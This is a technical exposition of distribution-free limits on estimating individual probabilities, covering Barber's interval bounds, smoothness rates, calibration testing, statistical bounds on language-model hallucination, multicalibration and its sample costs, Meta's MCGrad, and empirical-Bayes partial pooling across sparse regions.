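A hospital might want an interval for each patient that contains the true risk for 90% of patients, without assuming anything about how risk depends on the patient's features. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, works out how wide such intervals must be. She requires an interval computed from n labelled examples to contain the true probability at a random new input at least 90% of the time, for every possible distribution. This requirement is weak, because the method may fail at some inputs if it succeeds at enough others. Yet if inputs never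 repeat exactly, the intervals cannot shrink towards zero width as n grows, unless the outcomes are almost certain.

The proof compares two worlds. In the first, every input has a true probability of 0.5, so each label is a fair coin flip. In the second, all inputs come from a hidden list of a billion, and a coin flip fixed each one's label in advance, so the true probability for every input on the list is 0 or 1.

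If we draw n = 1,000 labelled examples from the list, the chance that any input comes up twice is at most n²/M, where M is the length of the list. That is 0.1% here, and a longer list makes it as small as we like. Without a repeat, the data look the same in both worlds, with 1,000 different inputs and labels that resemble coin flips, so a method must give the same intervals in both. In the second world, 90% of the intervals have to contain the true probability, which equals the label. So in the first world too, about 90% of the intervals must contain the new input's label, even though the true probability is 0.5.

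This alone doesn't force the intervals to be wide if a method may return any set of values. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the example of a set containing only 0, 0.5 and 1, which always contains the label but has zero length. A different hidden list rules out such sets. Each input on this list has its own probability, drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. These probabilities average 0.5, so labels seen once still look like fair coin flips. The method's set must now contain a random number between 0 and 1 at least 90% of the time. Since the chance that such a number falls in a set equals the set's total length, the expected length must be at least 0.9.

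Other mixtures give the minimum for other constant probabilities. When the constant probability is 0.8, for example, 60% of the listed inputs have a probability of 1 and the rest have probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| True probability at every input | Minimum expected length at 90% coverage |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 |

None of these figures depends on n. When the true probability is 0.5, the data don't help shorten the interval. A method that ignores them, returning the whole range from 0 to 1 nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time, already achieves the minimum average length of 0.9. Short intervals are possible only where the outcome is nearly certain.

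Barber's result applies to single inputs, not to frequencies across a region. In both worlds, about half of the events in any large region happen, and more labels from the region give a more precise estimate of that frequency. A model that always predicts 0.5 is calibrated on average in the first world and very nearly so in the second. Its grouping loss is large in the second world, but this cannot be detected from 1,000 examples.

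### When some inputs repeat

Some inputs repeat, such as answers to a short questionnaire. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) covers the range between a handful of possible inputs and infinitely many. It uses the effective support size M, the smallest number of distinct inputs that together account for a chosen share of the probability, say 80%. A questionnaire with 20 yes-or-no questions has 1,048,576 possible answer patterns, but if 80% of people give one of 3,000 patterns, M is at most 3,000.

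The threshold is at M = n². If M is much larger, the intervals stay wide, as they do when inputs never repeat. If M is much smaller, the shortest possible width is of order M^(1/4)/n^(1/2), which shrinks as n grows. Here are the figures for 10,000 labelled examples and M equally likely inputs:

| M | Chance that the next input is new | Expected pairs of matching examples | M^(1/4)/n^(1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
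| 100 | 0% | 500,000 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 5,000 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 50 | 0.32 |
| 100,000,000 | 99.99% | 0.5 | 1.00 |

In the third row, 99% of future inputs are new, but the data still carry some information about their probabilities, which comes from the 50 or so matching pairs. If a model predicts 0.5 for an input that appears twice, we can subtract 0.5 from each of the two labels and multiply the results. If the true probability is 0.5, the labels agree half the time, so the product is equally likely to be 0.25 or −0.25 and averages 0. If the true probability is 0 or 1, the labels always agree, so the product is always 0.25, the square of the model's error. We can't distinguish the two cases with a single label, because its squared distance from 0.5 is 0.25 in both.

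This also explains the formula. There are about n²/(2M) matching pairs, so the average product has an uncertainty of order √M/n. This is the uncertainty in the squared error, and its square root is M^(1/4)/n^(1/2).

Lee and Barber's method starts from any fitted model, estimates its typical error from the repeated inputs, and puts an interval around every prediction. The intervals all have the same half-width, except where they are cut off at 0 or 1. They are valid even if the model is poor, but a poor model makes them wide. Their coverage, like a marginal calibration guarantee, is an average over all inputs, so it can fail throughout a sparse region.

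The formula shows how the width scales but not its size. For inputs that never repeat and a constant probability of 0.5, Lee and Barber's general lower bound is about 0.07, whereas Barber's is 0.9. Lee and Barber also show that knowing the exact distribution of the inputs would not lower their bound, so collecting more unlabelled inputs would not help.

### What smoothness buys

In the hidden-list example, two almost identical patients can have risks of 0 and 1. Ruling this out, as most people would, makes it possible to learn about an input from nearby ones. The usual assumption is that the probability varies smoothly with the input, to a degree set by an exponent b. If b = 1, the probability can change at most in proportion to the distance between inputs. If b = 2, the same limit applies to its slope.

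With d features and known smoothness b, the best achievable error shrinks in proportion to n^(−b/(2b+d)), a classical result that Barber cites. When b is at most 1, averaging the labels of the k nearest neighbours achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. The noise in that average is of order 1/√k. The neighbours lie at a distance of order (k/n)^(1/d) from the new input, so their probabilities can differ from the new input's by about (k/n)^(b/d). Making the two errors equal gives k = n^(2b/(2b+d)) and the rate above.

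The number of features matters enormously. To halve the error, the data set must grow by these factors:

| Features | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 |
| 10 | 4,096 | 128 |
| 20 | 4.2 million | 4,096 |

With ten features, b = 1 and a million examples, the formula gives about ten as the number of neighbours to average, which leaves an error on the order of 0.3. Even with a million examples, each estimate is then about as reliable as a regional frequency computed from ten labels.

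Where inputs are sparse, the effective sample size n falls in proportion to their density. If inputs are 1,000 times less dense, the error is about ten times as large with one feature but only 1.8 times as large with ten. With ten features, however, the error is already large where data are dense.

Stronger assumptions help more. If the inputs lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the number of features, d, the surface's dimension can replace d. This may be why learning from photographs works at all. If a logistic model with a fixed number of features is exactly right, halving the error takes only four times the data.

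*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* notes that no finite sample can confirm the assumption that the true probability function is smooth. Barber also cites a proof that, for intervals at a fixed input, a method cannot start from a cautious smoothness assumption and safely give shorter intervals when the function turns out to be smoother. If the intervals only need to be right at most inputs, the method can adapt somewhat, up to twice the assumed smoothness.

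### Miscalibration that no test can find

A neural network's scores, like its inputs, rarely repeat exactly. Sparse data are therefore a problem even for calibration on average, which seems an easier target because it depends only on the model's score, a single number for a yes-or-no event. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives a precise counterpart, for calibration tests, to Ciosek and colleagues' warning about rapidly varying calibration functions.

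Suppose the event happens 10 percentage points more often than predicted in one tiny range of scores, 10 points less often in the next, and so on. The calibration error is 0.1, but the gaps cancel within any bin that covers many of these ranges. If the ranges are narrow enough, hardly any two examples fall in the same one, and the labels look as they would under a calibrated model. Lee and colleagues prove that if the gap may be any continuous function of the score, every test with a 5% false-alarm rate can miss an error of 0.1 at least 95% of the time, whatever the sample size. In such cases, the test does no better than raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

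If the gap has smoothness s, defined like b above, the smallest calibration error that a test can reliably detect is of order n^(−2s/(4s+K−1)) for a model with K classes. With s = 1 and two classes, detecting an error half as large takes 5.7 times as many examples. With ten classes it takes about 91 times as many, if the test covers the probabilities of all the classes. In experiments on image classifiers, Lee and colleagues tested only the confidence in the top answer, which reduces the problem to two classes.

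Their test keeps its false-alarm rate even if the smoothness assumption is wrong, but it may then miss large errors. They expect the assumption to fail badly for decision trees and forests trained on discrete features. Such failures seem unlikely in most neural networks, so the impossibility result is mainly a reason not to treat a passed test as proof of calibration. Histogram binning produces only a few distinct probabilities, each many times, so an evaluator can check them without assuming smoothness.

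### Facts that appear once in the training data

Smoothness is the wrong assumption for some inputs. A person's birthday can't be inferred from the birthday of someone with a similar name. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary, unlike systematic facts such as 17 < 252,395, which follow from rules. They show that when facts are arbitrary, a certain kind of calibrated language model must produce falsehoods, known as hallucinations.

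Kalai and Vempala define calibration by comparing how often a language model produces a statement with how often people write it. They treat the model as a generator that produces each possible statement with some probability. The generator is calibrated if, among all statements it produces with probability z, the average frequency in the text it learned from is also z.

As an example, suppose there are 1,000 true statements of some kind, all equally common in text, and 999,000 false ones that look just as plausible. A training set of 1,000 documents, each with one true statement, will contain about 632 of the true statements. The other 368 make up 36.8% of future text. About 368 documents contain a statement that appears only once, so the Good–Turing estimate is also about 37%. Here are three possible generators:

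| What the generator does | False statements | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Gives seen statements their true frequency and spreads the remaining 36.8% evenly over unseen ones | 36.8% | 0 |
| Produces all million statements equally often | 99.9% | 0 |
| Produces only the statements it has seen, all equally often | 0% | 0.368 |

The first generator has to give 36.8% of its probability to unseen statements, but it cannot tell the 368 true ones from the 999,000 false ones. The third avoids falsehoods by producing seen statements more often than people write them. Kalai and Vempala's bound describes this trade-off:

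hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − two small terms

The share is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training documents. The small terms depend on the size of the training set and on the ratio of falsehoods to facts. With a million documents and 100,000 falsehoods for every fact, these terms total about 0.01 at 99% confidence.

The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors and, in its simplest form, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. It does not apply to systematic facts, and it gives no reason to expect hallucinations about facts that appear many times. Kalai and Vempala suggest that published articles appear many times, so the bound does not explain why models invent references.

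A model can fail this kind of calibration and still have calibrated confidence in its answers. If asked for a stranger's birthday, a model could name a date with a confidence of 1 in 365. That confidence would be accurate even though the date would almost always be wrong. The model could also say that it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the bound to prompts and to such refusals. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, they expect a model that has only learned to imitate text to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always declined to answer would make no errors, but it would imitate the text poorly. They argue that hallucinations persist through later training partly because most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing scores better.

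Giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that under similar assumptions the hallucination rate depends on how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. In the example, a generator that gives them 20% will produce falsehoods almost 20% of the time, whether it is calibrated or not. More data can reduce the need to give probability to unseen statements, since with 10,000 documents instead of 1,000, hardly any true statements would remain unseen. Suzuki, He and Tian (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, likewise prove that enough good training data can make the probability of hallucination negligible. But a model that still gave 20% of its probability to unseen statements would hallucinate as much as before.

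Miao and Kearns (2026), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the bound by controlling how often facts appear in training. They first trained simple models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on 10,000 film records. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, so a hallucination rate well below 100% does not contradict the bound.

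They then fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies. In one run with T5-Small, 28% of the facts appeared once. Repeating 5% of the training examples ten times in the last stage raised miscalibration and cut hallucination by roughly 40%. Errors on direct questions, such as a named person's birthday, stayed about the same, so free generation and question answering can respond differently to the same change. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%. Miscalibration therefore doesn't reliably reduce hallucination. This is consistent with the bound, which limits only how low the hallucination rate can go.

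Many unseen statements are neither arbitrary nor settled by rules. Some untested chemical formulas, for example, are much more plausible than others. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) therefore drop the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If the plausible candidates each have between a 20% and a 50% chance of being true, a model that proposes them will produce, on average, one to four falsehoods for every discovery.

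In the main experiments, researchers trained two language models on known materials and tested them on materials that entered a database later. The models recovered more of the new materials when more of the training examples came from combinations of elements that appeared only once, even when the number of distinct combinations stayed fixed. On unseen materials from the same period as the training data, false proposals increased along with correct ones. When the researchers repeated the training data three or five times, calibration error grew with the share of one-off combinations, and the extra discoveries disappeared. These experiments match the theory only loosely, because a combination of elements seen once is not the same as a fact seen once. Still, they show that a model can sometimes do better on unseen cases than the hidden list would allow, because known materials carry information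 about new ones.

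## Multicalibration and small groups

A recalibration map that uses only the model's score applies the same correction to all inputs with that score, even if they come from different regions. Fitting a separate map for each sparse region leaves too few labels per map. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in a specified collection at once. It is a compromise between the two approaches because the groups can overlap and share labels.

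Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration as a safeguard against discrimination. They imagine a lender whose model gives everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that probability equals the community's average, the model is calibrated there, yet it treats reliable borrowers as bad risks. The model is not multicalibrated if the collection of groups being checked also includes one made up of the reliable borrowers.

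The collection of groups can be a short list, such as age bands and languages, or every group that a simple rule can define, such as all combinations of four attributes. It cannot include every possible set of inputs, because calibration on all of them would require the correct probability for each input.

### Finding and correcting gaps

Hébert-Johnson and her co-authors gave an algorithm that works for any collection of groups:

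1. Start with a prediction of 0.5 for every input, or with the predictions of an existing model.
2. Divide the predictions into levels, for example ten intervals of width 0.1. Each combination of a group and a level is a cell.
3. In every cell that is large enough, compare the average prediction with the frequency of the event among the labelled examples.
4. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, add it to every prediction in the cell, cutting off the results at 0 and 1.
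5. Repeat with the new predictions until no cell has a gap above the tolerance. Then give all inputs at the same level their average prediction.

Correcting one cell can make another miscalibrated, because groups overlap and corrected inputs may move to a different level. The algorithm still stops, since every correction brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities. If an input has true probability p and prediction x, adding δ to the prediction lowers its squared error by 2δ(p − x) − δ². When δ equals the average of p − x over the cell, the average reduction in the cell is 2δ² − δ² = δ². Correcting a cell that contains a share m of all inputs therefore lowers the overall mean squared error by mδ².

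A prediction of 0.5 is never more than 0.5 from the truth, so the mean squared error starts at 0.25 or less. If every corrected cell holds at least 0.1% of inputs and has a gap of at least 0.05, each correction reduces the error by at least 0.0000025, so there can be at most 100,000 corrections. This calculation assumes the gaps are known exactly. When they are estimated from labels, each correction reduces the error slightly less, but the argument still holds if the estimates are accurate enough.

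Multicalibration therefore need not make predictions less accurate overall, although *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the model becomes more complex. The implementation in *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) saves the corrections in a list and applies them to new inputs in the same order.

### Sharing labels between intersections

When groups overlap, a single correction can use labels from many small intersections. Suppose a calibration set has 10,000 quiz questions, spread evenly over 20 languages and 50 topics. Each language has 500 questions and each topic has 200, but each combination of language and topic has only ten. The model is 90% confident in every answer. It is right 80% of the time in Tamil and 90% in every other language.

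The algorithm finds the gap in the Tamil group and lowers the confidence to about 0.8 for all 50 topics. It estimates this correction from 500 labels, with a standard error of 0.018. Recalibrating each Tamil topic on its own ten labels would give a standard error of 0.126.

The gain depends on the Tamil topics having similar errors. If the model is right on 50% of Tamil legal questions and 80% of other Tamil questions, its average accuracy on Tamil questions is 79.4%. After the correction, the Tamil group as a whole is calibrated, but the model's confidence on Tamil legal questions is still 0.29 too high.

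The algorithm might find this remaining gap through the group of legal questions. Legal questions in other languages still have a confidence of 0.9, so those with a confidence near 0.8 are exactly the Tamil ones. But that cell has only ten labels, so the correction is as noisy as a map fitted to the region alone. If the algorithm had also lowered the confidence on legal questions in several other languages to 0.8, those questions would fall into the same cell and dilute the gap. Overlap between groups therefore helps correct errors that a small intersection shares with a larger group, but does little to correct errors specific to the intersection.

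### What a tolerance permits in a small group

Multicalibration is never exact in practice, and definitions differ in how they measure the remaining error. The most common one in recent theory is mass-weighted:

multicalibration error = the largest value, over all groups, of (group mass) × (ECE within the group)

A group with a mass of 0.001 can contribute at most 0.001 to the mass-weighted calibration error, even if the model gives a probability of 1 to events that never happen. The group therefore passes a tolerance of 0.01 whatever the model predicts for it, even if it is on the list of groups that multicalibration checks.

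Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead state the error relative to the group, so the same tolerance applies to large and small groups. They chose this partly because an absolute tolerance in each cell would let a model pass by spreading its predictions over many values, with few people at each. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a compromise in which the permitted mass-weighted error grows with the square root of the group's mass. The table gives the largest gap that passes a tolerance of 0.01 under each definition, for a group in which all predictions are equal.

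| Group mass | Mass-weighted | Square root of mass | Relative to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | any | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | any | 0.32 | 0.01 |

No finite sample can determine the event frequency in arbitrarily small groups, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues define multicalibration relative to a collection of groups that each have at least some minimum mass γ. With γ = 0.005, the collection cannot include a group of mass 0.001. Their definition also exempts a small fraction of each group, equal to the tolerance, because some prediction levels contain too few of the group's members to check. They acknowledge that if a community has received few loans, there may be too few examples for multicalibration to provide a meaningful guarantee within it.

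### Why multicalibration takes more data

A model can be calibrated on average by always predicting the overall event rate, and estimating that rate to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² examples. In April 2026, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* showed that reaching a mass-weighted multicalibration error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ examples, up to logarithmic factors, when the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks.

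With a fixed number of groups, the number of examples needed is still of order 1/ε². Ten groups divide the inputs into at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 membership patterns, and the model can predict the observed frequency for each pattern. A pattern of mass m receives about nm of the n examples, so its observed frequency is off by about 1/√(nm), which adds √(m/n) to the error after weighting by mass. Over K patterns these terms add up to at most √(K/n), so about K/ε² examples are enough. The prediction for a pattern with ten examples may still be badly wrong, but it adds little to the total error because the pattern's mass is small. Since K can double with every new group, this method soon needs too many examples as groups are added.

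The proof that 1/ε³ examples are necessary constructs a difficult case. It uses about 1/ε equally common inputs, ordered so that the true probability rises in steps. At each input, a hidden bit moves the probability up or down by an amount of order ε. For any given prediction, the true probability is lower than the prediction on one side of some point in the order and higher on the other. In a large group that contains both sides, overestimates and underestimates could cancel.

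A small collection of specially constructed groups prevents this. Weighted combinations of these groups approximate every division of the row into a left and a right part, so a model with a small error in every group must be close to the true probability at most inputs. Anyone with such a model could then recover the hidden bits. Distinguishing two probabilities that differ by ε takes about 1/ε² labels per input, and there are 1/ε inputs, so the total is about 1/ε³. For ε = 0.01, that is 100 inputs with 10,000 labels each, or a million labels, compared with 10,000 for calibration on average.

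The difficult case thus consists of small regions, each with a mass of about ε, where labels from one region give no information about the hidden bit in another. Because of the groups, the model must learn every region separately.

Adding more groups requires comparatively few extra examples. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, reports that Noarov and Roth reached an error of ε with about 1/ε³ + log(number of groups)/ε² examples. Ignoring constants, at ε = 0.01 a million groups would add about 138,000 examples to the million required by the 1/ε³ term. Noarov and Roth's model always gives the same input the same prediction, whereas the method in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* draws each prediction at random.

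These methods go through the groups one by one, which is impossible for a collection such as all small decision trees. Okoroafor studies algorithms that can access the groups only through a search procedure, which returns the group that best fits a set of weighted examples. His algorithm needs about d/ε³ examples, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the collection is. When d is about 1/ε² and ε is 0.01, it needs about 10 billion examples, while a method that can list the groups needs about 100 million. Okoroafor proves that no algorithm limited to a reasonable number of searches can do much better in such cases.

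The number of examples needed also grows when a model predicts several linked features of an outcome, such as the mean, variance and skewness of a patient's length of stay in hospital. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) show in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* that k such features require about 1/ε^(k+2) examples when k is 2 or more. The features have to be predicted together. If every patient in one ward stays one day and every patient in an equally large ward stays two, the variance is 0 in each ward but 0.25 in the two combined, so no prediction of variance alone can be calibrated in each ward and in the combined group.

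### A group with one input in a thousand

Suppose a hospital wants a calibration error of at most 0.05 within a group of mass 0.001. To guarantee this under the mass-weighted definition, it has to set ε to 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Aim | Formula | Random draws |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the event frequency in this group to within 0.05 | 1/(0.001 × 0.05²) | 400,000 |
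| Calibration on average, error 0.00005 | 1/ε² | 400 million |
| Multicalibration, error 0.00005 | 1/ε³ | 8 trillion |

Most of the difference comes from unnecessary precision. The same ε applies to every group, so a group with half of the population would have to be accurate to 0.0001. A relative tolerance avoids this. If the average prediction only has to match the event frequency in each group overall, rather than at each prediction level, the method of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues needs about log(number of groups)/(α²γ) examples, where α is the tolerance relative to the group. For α = 0.05, γ = 0.001 and 1,000 groups, this is 400,000 × 6.9, or about 2.8 million. Covering all 1,000 groups adds only the factor of 6.9, which is the natural logarithm of 1,000.

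Calibration at every level within those groups is harder to guarantee. The cells depend on the current predictions, which depend on labels the algorithm has already used. If it keeps using the same labels to choose and correct cells, it begins to fit the noise in those labels. Using fresh labels for every correction would prevent this but would take much more data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead add random noise to the comparisons, which limits the influence of any single label and lets the algorithm reuse the data. Their bound on the sample size is proportional to log(number of groups)/(α^5.5 γ^1.5). For the same α and γ, the factor multiplying the logarithm is about 450 billion.

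The theorems leave out constant factors, so these figures don't predict how much data a real project will need. The lower bound also applies to learners that must succeed on every possible distribution, including the staircase with its hidden bits and specially constructed groups. A hospital may need less data because it usually has a limited list of groups and a model that already predicts fairly well, and errors in one group often resemble errors in another. The 400,000 draws are harder to avoid unless labels from outside the group carry information about it.

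### Checking a finished model

A regulator may want to measure the multicalibration error of a model that somebody else trained. With a short list of groups, the regulator only has to calculate the error in each one. For a rich collection of groups, Okoroafor shows that about (d + m)/ε² examples are enough to estimate the error to within ε, where m is the number of different prediction values the model uses, so data are not the main obstacle.

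The computation can be much harder because a group's error adds up the absolute gaps at all prediction values, and the worst group may have positive gaps at some values and negative gaps at others. A straightforward method tries every pattern of signs and searches for the group that best fits each one. There are 1,024 patterns for ten values and about 10³⁰ for 100. Okoroafor proves that even approximating the error closely is NP-hard for some collections of groups, so no efficient method exists under standard assumptions. A rougher estimate takes fewer than 4m searches, where m is the number of prediction values, but it may be off by a factor of √m, which is ten for 100 values.

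For some collections of groups, training a multicalibrated model is therefore easier than measuring how far an existing model is from multicalibration. Even a precise estimate of that distance is little help in judging calibration on a rare group, because each group's error is weighted by its share of the population.

### When post-processing helps

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) compared multicalibration algorithms with simpler methods on five tables of personal and financial data, two text datasets and two image datasets. They defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each dataset and measured the calibration error of the worst group, mostly with a version of ECE that smooths over nearby predictions instead of using bins.

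On the tabular datasets, multicalibration rarely improved models that were already well calibrated on average, such as simple neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. For a neural network on a medical survey, the original multicalibration algorithm raised the worst-group error from 0.086 to 0.104 and lowered accuracy from 86.4% to 83.5%. Mortgage applications were an exception, with the error falling by 0.03 to 0.07. Multicalibration greatly improved poorly calibrated models, such as naive Bayes, but isotonic regression often improved them nearly as much.

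Although isotonic regression ignores the groups, it can work when they share most of their miscalibration, because correcting the overall scores then helps all of them.

Multicalibration did better on text and images, where there were more data. The original algorithm reduced the worst-group error in five of six experiments. Its best result was a drop from 0.07 to 0.02, for a model that detects cancer in tissue images. Isotonic regression also reduced it in four of the six. For a model that detects toxic comments, isotonic regression lowered the error from 0.060 to 0.032, while the multicalibration algorithms lowered it only to 0.043.

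Both multicalibration algorithms in the study work best on labelled examples that the model has not trained on, and they need more of these examples than ordinary recalibration does. On the mortgage data, Hansen and colleagues found that worst-group calibration error was lowest when they held out 40% of the training data, but accuracy was highest when they held out 10%. Holding out 40% instead of 10% lowered accuracy by about 2%. For a rare group with 100 labelled examples, holding out 40% would leave 60 for training and 40 for correcting the model's predictions.

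Reusing the training data avoids that division but often works badly. A neural network may fit its training data so closely that the algorithm finds no gaps to correct, even when large gaps remain on new inputs. On a set of credit defaults, reuse raised the worst-group error of many models by 0.05 to 0.10 compared with holding data out.

Hansen and colleagues excluded groups with less than 0.5% of the data because the algorithms tend to overfit them. Their smallest data set has about 10,000 examples, so a group at that limit has about 50, including test examples. Their results therefore give no direct evidence about regions with 0.1% of inputs, where overfitting would be worse.

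### Multicalibration at Meta

The largest reported use of multicalibration is MCGrad, a system that Meta has applied to hundreds of models. Meta's engineers often struggled to name the groups that needed protection, so MCGrad takes a list of features, such as age and country, and looks for miscalibrated groups itself.

MCGrad does this with gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that remain. The trees can split on the features and on the model's current prediction, so a leaf can represent a group at a particular prediction level. The original algorithm must round its predictions to a finite set of values at every step. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) identifies this rounding as part of the reason such methods are difficult to make useful. MCGrad avoids fixed levels by learning the split points from the data.

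Each round adds the trees' output to the log-odds and rescales the result. The corrected predictions may be miscalibrated in new places, so the next round takes them as an input. MCGrad stops when another round would raise the log loss on separate validation data. If the first round would raise it, MCGrad leaves the model unchanged.

Another safeguard limits how small a leaf can be. The sum of f(1 − f) over the examples in a leaf, where f is the current prediction, must be at least 20. A leaf needs about 2,020 examples if the predictions are 0.01, compared with 80 if they are 0.5. The rule requires the most examples for extreme predictions, where a leaf may easily contain no events by chance.

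Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 27 models in live use, all of which already had Platt scaling. They ran A/B tests, which split live traffic between two versions of a model, and the MCGrad version did significantly better for 24 of the 27. The tests used the metric Meta had chosen for each model, so they show practical value but don't measure calibration in small groups. In a separate evaluation of 120 models, ECE improved for 86% and worsened by at least 7.6% for the worst tenth. In a sample of these worst cases that the researchers examined, the cause was mostly mistakes in how engineers had specified the training and test data.

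On 11 public data sets, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by an average of 56% over a large set of automatically generated groups, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and her co-authors. Tax and colleagues see their results as contradicting the finding that isotonic regression is often competitive. Differences in the amount of data may explain part of the disagreement. MCGrad reduced the error by 3% on the medical survey, which had 11,000 examples, and by 93% on an employment data set with 3.2 million.

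Tax and colleagues measure miscalibration by dividing each group's error by its sampling noise and reporting the largest result, which gives more weight to large groups. Among ten predictions of 0.9, an error of 0.3 is about three times the noise. Among 100,000, an error of 0.01 is more than ten times the noise, so the larger group determines the score even though its error is 30 times smaller. If the errors stay the same, the measure also grows with the size of the data set, which leaves more room for improvement on large data sets.

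The main results are not broken down by segment size, for either the public data or Meta's own models. By default, MCGrad requires at least 160 examples in every leaf, so a region with 0.1% of the inputs can have its own leaf only if there are at least about 160,000 training examples. With fewer, any correction the region receives also depends on the other inputs in its leaf.

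## Partial pooling across regions

A leaf in one of MCGrad's trees corrects all its inputs by the same amount, even if they come from regions with different errors. Partial pooling gives each region its own correction, a weighted average of the gap between predictions and labels in that region and the typical gap across regions. The fewer labels a region has, the less weight its own gap gets.

### The shrinkage formula

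A region's gap is its accuracy minus the model's confidence there, so a negative gap means overconfidence. Partial pooling usually uses a two-level hierarchical model. At the upper level, the true gaps of all regions follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. At the lower level, the gap observed in a region's labels equals its true gap plus sampling noise with variance σ² = p(1 − p)/n, where n is the number of labels and p is the region's accuracy.

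There are then two sources of information about a region's gap. One is the mean μ, which typically misses the region's true gap by τ. The other is the observed gap, which typically misses it by σ. The best combination weights each source by the inverse of its variance, which gives

estimated gap = μ + w × (observed gap − μ), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

With many labels, σ² is close to 0 and w is close to 1, so the estimate stays near the observed gap. With few labels, w is small and the estimate stays near μ. Statisticians call this pull towards the mean "shrinkage".

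Suppose the gaps centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.05. In one region the model is 80% confident, but only 55% of its answers in the calibration set are right, an observed gap of −0.25. If the region has 20 labels, the noise variance at the predicted rate is 0.8 × 0.2/20 = 0.008. The weight on the observed gap is 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.008) = 0.24, and the corrected probability is 0.80 − 0.24 × 0.25 = 0.74. If the region has 500 labels, the weight is 0.89 and the corrected probability is 0.58.

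The small correction for 20 labels follows from the assumptions. A true gap of −0.25 would be five standard deviations from the mean, but an observed gap that low would occur in about 7 of every 1,000 regions with 20 labels.

### Estimating how much regions differ

Partial pooling needs values for μ and τ, which empirical Bayes methods estimate from the same labels. Observed gaps vary partly because regions differ and partly because of noise, so their variance is τ² + σ², and subtracting the noise variance σ² leaves τ². If 100 regions with 20 labels each have observed gaps with a variance of 0.0105, and noise accounts for 0.008 of it, the remaining 0.0025 is the estimate of τ², so τ is estimated as 0.05.

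*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) derives a version for groups of unequal size. This version weights each group's squared distance from the average by the number of examples in the group, and sets negative estimates of τ² to 0. It estimates μ by averaging the groups' observed values with weights of 1/(τ² + σ²).

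Even 2,000 labels in 100 regions give only a rough estimate of τ. The 95% range for τ in the example runs from 0 to about 0.07, so the weight for each region could be anything from 0 to 0.40. With ten regions instead of 100, the estimate of τ² would be 0 about a third of the time, and every region would then get the same correction.

The estimate of τ gives more weight to larger groups, so it mainly reflects how much dense regions differ from one another. Sparse regions may differ more.

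### Lower error on average, not in every region

The table compares three ways of treating regions whose gaps have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Errors are root-mean-square values over all such regions, with μ and τ known and the noise calculated at an accuracy of 0.8.

| Labels in the region | Weight on own labels | Error using own labels only | Error with partial pooling | Error with no correction |
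|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.126 | 0.046 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.089 | 0.044 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.040 | 0.031 | 0.050 |
| 500 | 0.89 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.050 |

Partial pooling has the lowest average error in every row, but in the sparsest regions it is barely better than not recalibrating at all. It does much better there than recalibrating each region separately, mostly because it gives little weight to noisy labels.

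The improvement over separate estimates does not require the true gaps to follow a normal distribution. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2020) cites James and Stein's 1961 result that shrinkage lowers the mean squared error averaged over all units (here, regions) even if the true effects are fixed numbers. The paper adds that estimates for some individual units may become less accurate.

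Those units are the ones far from the mean. For a region with true gap g, shrinking towards 0 gives a larger expected squared error than using the region's own labels alone if g² is greater than 2τ² + σ². With 20 labels, this happens when the gap is more than 0.11 in either direction. If the assumed distribution is right, only about 2% of regions have gaps that large.

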